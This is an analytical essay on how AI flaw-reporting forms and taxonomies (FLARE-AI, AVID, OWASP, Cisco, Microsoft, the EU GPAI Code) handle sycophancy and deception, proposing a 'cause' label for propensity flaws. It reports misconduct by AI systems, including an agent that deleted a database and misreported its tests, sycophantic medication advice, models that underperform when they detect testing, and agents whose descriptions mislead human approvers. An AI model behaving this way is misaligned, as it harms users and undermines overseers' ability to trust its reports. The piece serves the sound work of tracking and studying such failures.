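During the consultation, researchers pointed out that sycophancy and subtle misinformation can look minor in one conversation but be severe at scale. The team responded by asking for two severity ratings on the form, one for individuals and one for society. This is an improvement for cases like GPT-4o, where a small effect on each person could add up across hundreds of millions of users. But nothing in the paper suggests that the feedback also led to a flaw type for sycophancy.

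The tester has to choose a flaw type, and the closest OWASP category, Misinformation, doesn't fit "Trust yourself." The harm types fit better, since both physical and psychological harm are plausible. Researchers found "autonomy" ambiguous in an early version because it could refer to the user's independence or to an AI system that copies itself, though harm to a user's autonomy might seem the best match.

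So a form that accepts any flaw may still have no label for sycophancy. The tester can write "sycophancy" in the description, where a human reader will understand it but a program that sorts reports by label will miss it. A report may also have few labels to sort by. In the published sample, which concerns an attack that extracts part of a model, the classification field holds only the answers to the three opening questions. The sample shows no OWASP category, though one may appear in its embedded copy of the raw report, which the paper abbreviates.

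### Moving the report to another database

FLARE-AI can convert a report into other organizations' formats. Longpre and colleagues say that the conversion preserves the report's meaning, and that their harm taxonomy aligns with AVID's categories well enough for automatic classification.

That seems optimistic for sycophancy. If the converter works from the harm, the medication report would probably get AVID's Psychological Safety code, which is defined in terms of unwanted content. If it works from the flaw type, Misinformation would most naturally become Accuracy. Neither code would show that the model gives in to its users, and a converter can't preserve that distinction if the target taxonomy has no category for it.

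Routing raises a similar problem. FLARE-AI sends security vulnerabilities to CERT and harms that have already happened to incident databases. A tendency that has been measured but has hurt nobody is neither, so the natural recipients of a report about it are AVID and the developer. At the developer, the report can go to security, privacy, safeguards or user support, depending on the harm selected. The people who could change the reward signals may not be on any of those teams.

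Longpre and colleagues respond to such objections by pointing out that FLARE-AI's code is open, so organizations that adopt it can add failure modes to its taxonomies or replace a taxonomy entirely. This is a good answer for a single organization, which could add a sycophancy label within days.

It works less well for organizations that exchange reports. One adopter might add "sycophancy" to mean giving in on facts, while another might add "excessive validation" to mean emotional support for bad decisions. Someone would have to map one term to the other, and a recipient that kept OWASP's list would still file both under Misinformation. Adding a term to FLARE-AI's shared vocabulary, which the project hosts alongside the form, would help more because every adopter could use the same term, though it would still need a definition that the adopters accepted.

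### Searching, counting and comparing

The page for Incident 1152, in which an agent deleted a database and misreported its own tests, shows how hard it is to find similar cases without a suitable label. The AI Incident Database uses textual similarity to suggest related incidents, and here it suggests photos of Black people labeled as gorillas, a security robot that drove into a fountain, and a chess channel that YouTube banned by mistake. The editors suggest a much closer match, in which Google's Gemini CLI reportedly deleted a user's files. But the two cases share the deletion, so the page would be little help to a reader looking for other agents that made false reports.

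Such a reader could use MIT's labels instead, but she would have to go through the 253 incidents under 7.3, where Replit is, and probably the 105 under 3.1 as well. Those 358 incidents are more than a third of what the AI Incident Database had labeled under MIT's taxonomies by July. She would still miss any incidents the database hadn't labeled yet.

If FLARE-AI succeeds, counts could instead be too high. One sycophancy report could become a record in three databases under three labels, and a researcher who added up the records would count three findings. The sample report includes a unique identifier, so recipients could prevent this by keeping the identifier in their records. That wouldn't help with the many reports that people file in other ways.

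Inconsistent classification may harm comparisons between models most, because the error is easy to miss. Suppose two testers measure sycophancy in different chatbots and find the same rate. One files the result in AVID under Accuracy and the other under Psychological Safety, and both choices are defensible. A company choosing between the chatbots then filters AVID by Accuracy and finds a problem with only one.

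## Would a separate category for propensity flaws work?

With a shared label for sycophancy, the company in the last example could have found both chatbots. Cisco, Microsoft and the European Commission have each published a classification that nearly includes such a label.

### What Cisco, Microsoft and the EU have named

In *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report*, Chang, Saade and colleagues (2025) set out to cover AI security and AI safety in one taxonomy. They define AI safety as helping AI systems behave ethically, reliably, fairly, transparently and in line with human values, which seems to include not flattering or misleading people. But they sort the taxonomy's 40 techniques and 112 subtechniques under 19 objectives, which they define as "high-level attacker goals".

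The closest objective is "Harmful / Misleading / Inaccurate Content" (OB-015). Its 25 subtechniques are kinds of content that a model may produce with or without an attack. One is "Scams and Deception", which a September 2025 list from Cisco defines as deceiving people or organizations into giving up money or assets, or deceiving them for personal gain. Replit's agent didn't profit from its false reports, so they fit better under another subtechnique, "Hallucinations / Misinformation". Cisco therefore covers deception mostly indirectly, and the December 2025 taxonomy has no entry for sycophancy.

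Cisco's label "Unauthorized Medical Advice" covers the chatbot reply that tells a user to trust himself and stop his medication, which several other schemes miss. But the label applies because of the topic. If the same chatbot encouraged a woman to cut off her sister, the label wouldn't apply, although the tendency would be the same. Sorting by content works for malware or hate speech, which a reader can usually recognize from the output. But whether "this is a brilliant plan" is sycophantic depends on the plan and on what the model would have told someone who disliked it.

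Two other subtechniques, "Reinforcement Biasing" and "Reinforcement Signal Corruption", sound like what went wrong with GPT-4o. They come under "Feedback Loop Manipulation", which is an attacker's goal, like the other 18.

Microsoft's taxonomy comes from its AI Red Team, which attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses. Microsoft's *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025) places it in the same line of work as the 2020 project that became ATLAS. However, the taxonomy also includes failures that don't involve an attacker. *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems*, by Bryan, Severi and colleagues, separates security failures, which compromise a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability, from safety failures, which typically harm users or society.

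None of the 27 failure modes in that first version, from April 2025, has sycophancy or deception in its name. The best match for sycophancy is "Bias amplification". In its example, a user keeps sharing misogynistic views with an agent, which stores them in its memory and over time starts promoting them to him. An agent could do the same with a user's mistaken beliefs about vaccines, but an annotator might not consider that bias.

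Deception could fit several categories. "User impersonation" covers an agent that poses as a human. "Insufficient intelligibility for meaningful consent" covers an agent that asks permission to send an email but doesn't mention the recipient or the contents, which is close to what Shi and colleagues call omission. "Hallucinations" covers false statements that the agent presents as fact.

Microsoft also uses the term "Agent misalignment" for a model that pursues something its user or creator doesn't want. Bryan and colleagues say it can arise from benign problems in the data or the model, as well as from attacks. But they list it as an effect, meaning a consequence of some failure mode. If training made an agent misreport its work, an analyst could record the effect but might have no failure mode to list as its cause.

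The reason may be their scope, since Bryan and colleagues leave out failures that agents inherit from the underlying model unless the agent adds something new. Sycophancy is mostly inherited, although an agent that remembers its user's opinions for months arguably adds something new.

Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (June 2026) announced version 2.0 of the taxonomy, with seven new failure modes. Most describe attacks, such as hiding instructions in an image, and none is sycophancy or deception by the model. One of the new defenses would still help against a deceptive agent. When an agent asks a person for approval, Microsoft recommends summarizing the agent's pending tool calls instead of relying on the agent's own description of them. This should work whether an attacker or the agent's training made that description misleading.

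The EU comes closest to a category for propensity flaws. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), a chapter of a larger code for developers of general-purpose AI (GPAI), applies only to the few that provide the most advanced models. An appendix lists ten "model propensities", defined as a model's inclinations or tendencies to exhibit some behaviors or patterns. The third is a "tendency to deploy capabilities in harmful ways (e.g. to manipulate or deceive)".

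The Code seems to cover deception directly. A mention in an example wouldn't normally be enough, but the Code also defines deception in its glossary, as "model behaviours that systematically produce false beliefs in others", and names it again as a possible source of loss of control. The definition resembles the one Shi and colleagues use and doesn't require intent, though it includes a model that notices a test and underperforms on purpose. The Code lists the ability to deceive separately, among capabilities, so a developer can record that a model is good at deceiving people but rarely does it.

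Sycophancy isn't on the list of ten propensities. The list isn't exhaustive, and a developer could assess sycophancy under "misalignment with human intent" or, when the user is wrong about a fact, under the tendency to hallucinate or produce misinformation. The examples of risks that developers have to draw on also include public mental health. A developer already worried about sycophancy can therefore address it, but one who isn't could go through the whole list without considering it.

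The Code's propensities are factors to consider when assessing risk, and nobody has to attach them to records. Developers report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, and their reports must include a root cause analysis and any related patterns, such as aggregate data on near misses. Developers could describe a propensity in the free text of either.

None of the databases described earlier appears to label its records with any of these classifications, but Cisco says that AIUC-1, a standard for evaluating AI agents, will map its requirements to Cisco's labels. Chang and colleagues propose adding fields for their labels to STIX, the threat-sharing format, so that organizations could exchange reports of prompt injection and model poisoning. Their labels don't include sycophancy.

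### The case for a category

Except where a name appears, the arguments from here on are analysis and not published positions.

The simplest argument for a separate category is that people could find and count reports of propensity flaws without searching several AVID codes or reading hundreds of loosely related incidents.

A category also affects what people test for. Microsoft tells red teams to make the seven new failure modes mandatory areas of coverage, and Chang and colleagues expect their objectives and techniques to become templates for test cases. Microsoft chose the seven because a year of red-team engagements had produced enough evidence for them. Red teams mostly attack systems, so most of that evidence is about attacks. A behavior that isn't on the list gets fewer tests, so there is less evidence for adding it to the next version. One way to break this cycle is to add a category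 before the evidence is complete.

A separate category might also help reports reach the people who train models. Cisco describes executives using its attacker objectives and security leads using its attack techniques, but neither group normally decides how much weight users' thumbs-up ratings get in training. If reports were labeled by behavior, a developer could send every sycophancy report to the team that makes that decision. This is harder when the reports are labeled only as psychological harm.

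People easily judge an unnamed failure to be out of scope. Bryan and colleagues sensibly left out failures that agents inherit from their models, because their subject was agents. But OWASP's list for language models covers sycophancy only indirectly, under Misinformation. The maintainers of each list can reasonably leave the problem to another list, so none of the lists covers it properly.

An argument in CeSIA's AI safety textbook also supports acting soon. It holds that measuring propensities becomes more important as models approach dangerous capabilities, and might be the main way to prevent a catastrophe at very high levels of capability, because safety depends more on a model's inclinations once it can do serious harm. This applies better to deception than to flattery. It also assumes that the measurements still work on such models, but a model that can tell when it is being tested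 could make them useless.

### Objections and replies

Security specialists could object that their lists would lose focus. Cisco's taxonomy, for example, includes 25 kinds of harmful content among its 112 subtechniques, so profanity formally counts as a way for an attacker to reach a goal. A security engineer who wants a list of attacks has to skip more than a fifth of the subtechniques.

The best reply to the objection is to add the category only to databases that already accept failures without an attacker, not to attack catalogs. I think this works, but it means accepting the objection for ATLAS and CVE. The objection is weak against AVID and the incident databases.

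The next objection is that nobody can apply a category consistently when experts disagree about which behaviors belong in it, as they do with sycophancy. Labeling narrower behaviors that two people can recognize in a transcript would reduce this problem. For example, reviewers would have little reason to disagree about "abandons a correct answer when the user objects," though "praises work that doesn't deserve it" is harder to apply because someone has to judge the work. An organization can also choose a definition of deception and use it before philosophers settle whether models have intentions, as the EU's glossary shows.

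This reply works for factual sycophancy and for deception in the broad sense, but less well for emotional validation, where raters would probably disagree about many individual conversations. Strategic deception remains difficult because a typical report lacks the evidence for it. A category could address both problems by requiring a narrower label under "sycophancy" or "deception" and allowing "unknown" for motive.

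A more philosophical objection is that calling a model too agreeable involves a judgment about how it should behave. Some people want a companion app that takes their side, and database maintainers who record such an app as flawed are arguably deciding for those people what they should want.

One reply is to judge the model by its developer's own standard. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Behavior Specification Transparency* (2025), the EU Code has developers specify the principles a model should follow, how to prioritize them and what to refuse, and provide its system prompt. GovAI's *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* proposes criteria for checking these specifications, including whether the system prompts a developer submits are largely inconsistent with those outsiders have extracted.

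This reply only partly succeeds. The specification is in a report to the AI Office, and the developer has to publish only a summary of that report, and only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. An outside tester may therefore never see the full standard. The approach also shares the main weakness of coordinated flaw disclosure, which is that a developer can avoid violations by promising less.

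A better reply is that the existing lists already depend on value judgments. Cisco has labels for profanity and for "Social Division and Polarization", and AVID records social bias. Somebody had to decide that these were harmful and where they begin, and people disagree about them too. If value judgments ruled out sycophancy, they would also rule out much of what these lists already include. Still, the objection shows that a record should name the standard behind it, so that readers who reject the standard can ignore the record.

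The last group of objections is practical. A tendency has no exploit, no clean threshold and no single patch.

The lack of an exploit matters for CVE but hardly matters for databases that don't require an attacker. The lack of a threshold is more serious, since no particular rate of sycophancy separates a sound model from a flawed one. But a record can compare rates without a threshold. Suppose a chatbot encourages a harmful decision in 60 of 500 test conversations, and its previous version did so in 30 of 500. The increase is six percentage points, with a 95% margin of error of about 3.5 points if the conversations are independent. The new version is very probably worse on this test, whatever rate anyone considers acceptable.

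The lack of a patch is the hardest of these problems. A software vulnerability record needs little attention once it names the version that fixed the bug, but a propensity record goes out of date with every retraining. The EU Code has a workable rule for incidents, which count as resolved once the developer has taken corrective measures to repair the harm where possible and to assess and mitigate the related risks. A database could use a similar rule and give the date and result of the latest test in place of "fixed". Somebody would still have to pay for the retests, and without them, two-year-old rates could mislead buyers about models that have since improved or got worse.

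### One report under four designs

The medication example from FLARE-AI can show how a category might work in practice. Whatever the design, a record of the tester's finding would need roughly these fields:

- Model: the name and version (or the dates of access, if the developer updates it without notice), the system prompt and the settings.
- Behavior: "encourages a user who wants to stop prescribed medication", in words that another tester could apply.
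- Prompt distribution: who wrote the prompts, what kinds of user they imitate and in what proportions, and how long the conversations are.
- Measured rate: 60 of 500, or 12%, with a margin of about three points.
- Comparison rates: say, 10 of 500 when the user asks about stopping without revealing what he wants, and 30 of 500 for the previous version.
- Scoring: the person or program that judged the replies, and how often a second judge agreed.
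- Standard: the rule or policy that the behavior violates.
- Harm: none so far, with physical harm possible.

The rate means very little without the prompt distribution, which is easy to leave out. Suppose the chatbot gives in to 2% of calm users and 22% of users who plead with it. A tester who uses equal numbers of each will measure 12%, while one whose users plead only a tenth of the time will measure 4%, and both results are correct for the same model. The EU Code covers this under external validity, which developers can demonstrate by documenting how a test environment differs from the real world.

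The comparison rate of 10 in 500 helps separate sycophancy from ignorance, and the rate of 30 in 500 shows that the problem got worse with the update.

Four designs could hold this record, and each would add some fields of its own:

| Design | Added fields | Entries for the medication report |
|---|---|---|
| New top-level domain | Domain; subcategory | Behavior; sycophancy |
| Label for cause beside the label for harm | Type of harm; whether it has happened; cause; confidence in the cause | Physical; not yet; model propensity (sycophancy); probable |
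| Library of taxonomies | Taxonomy and version; label; who assigned it (repeated for each taxonomy) | OWASP LLM list, 2026: Misinformation. A new sycophancy taxonomy, version 1: endorses a harmful plan |
| Separate registry | Test protocol; rate for each version; developer's response; date of next test; linked incidents | Medication test, version 1; 6%, then 12%; none yet; next release; none |

A new domain, such as a fourth beside AVID's Security, Ethics and Performance, would be the most visible option. Anyone opening the taxonomy would see that it covers model behavior, and a single filter would find the relevant reports. But the domain's boundary would be hard to draw. The EU's ten propensities include discriminatory bias, hallucination and unreliable performance, so a domain that followed the EU's list would take over much of what AVID files under Ethics and Performance. A narrower domain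 for only sycophancy and deception would avoid that, but AVID would have to explain why bias, which is also a tendency, belongs elsewhere. AVID would also have to relabel old records or accept that searches of the new domain would miss them.

A label for cause leaves the existing harm categories in place. The medication report stays labeled as physical harm and a report about a ruined business stays labeled as financial loss, but a search for sycophancy finds both. If a fraudster talks an agreeable chatbot into a refund, an annotator can select both "attacker" and "model propensity", which would be impossible with only one label per record.

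The weakness of this design is that causes are harder to establish than harms. The tester here has a comparison that supports "sycophancy", but an annotator working from a news story usually doesn't. GMF's distinction between known and potential causes would help, as would an "unknown" option that annotators felt free to use. The field should also record only the model's tendency that caused the harm, not why the model has that tendency.

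A library of taxonomies, such as AVID's, is probably the quickest to set up, because nobody has to agree on anything first. One group can publish a taxonomy that limits sycophancy to factual questions, another can publish one that includes flattery, and a record can have labels from both. But this makes cases of sycophancy harder to count, because a missing label may mean that the behavior was absent or only that nobody applied the relevant taxonomy.

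Translating between taxonomies can also introduce errors. In its September 2025 list, Cisco matched "Scams and Deception" to OWASP's Prompt Injection and to ATLAS's External Harms. A program that followed this mapping would turn a report of a deceptive model into a report of an attack. The same list cites OWASP's 2025 numbers, several of which now belong to different risks, so the field for the taxonomy's version is essential.

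A separate registry would suit the evidence best. It could store a series of rates for each model, require a standard test, and show whether a tendency came back after retraining. The registry of scheming-related posts and METR's list of agent incidents suggest that specialists will create categories for deception when they control the form. Neither measures rates, though, so a registry of propensities would be a new kind of project with ongoing testing costs. Reporters would also have one more place to send reports, and security teams and buyers who already consult AVID or OWASP might never look at it.

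For existing databases, a label for cause seems the best choice. It requires the fewest changes and still works when the motive is unknown or an attacker is also involved. A shared taxonomy in AVID's library could supply the definitions, so each database wouldn't have to write its own. A registry would be worth adding if someone paid for regular retesting. Without that funding, the medication report would probably be more useful in AVID, where people already look, even with an imperfect label.
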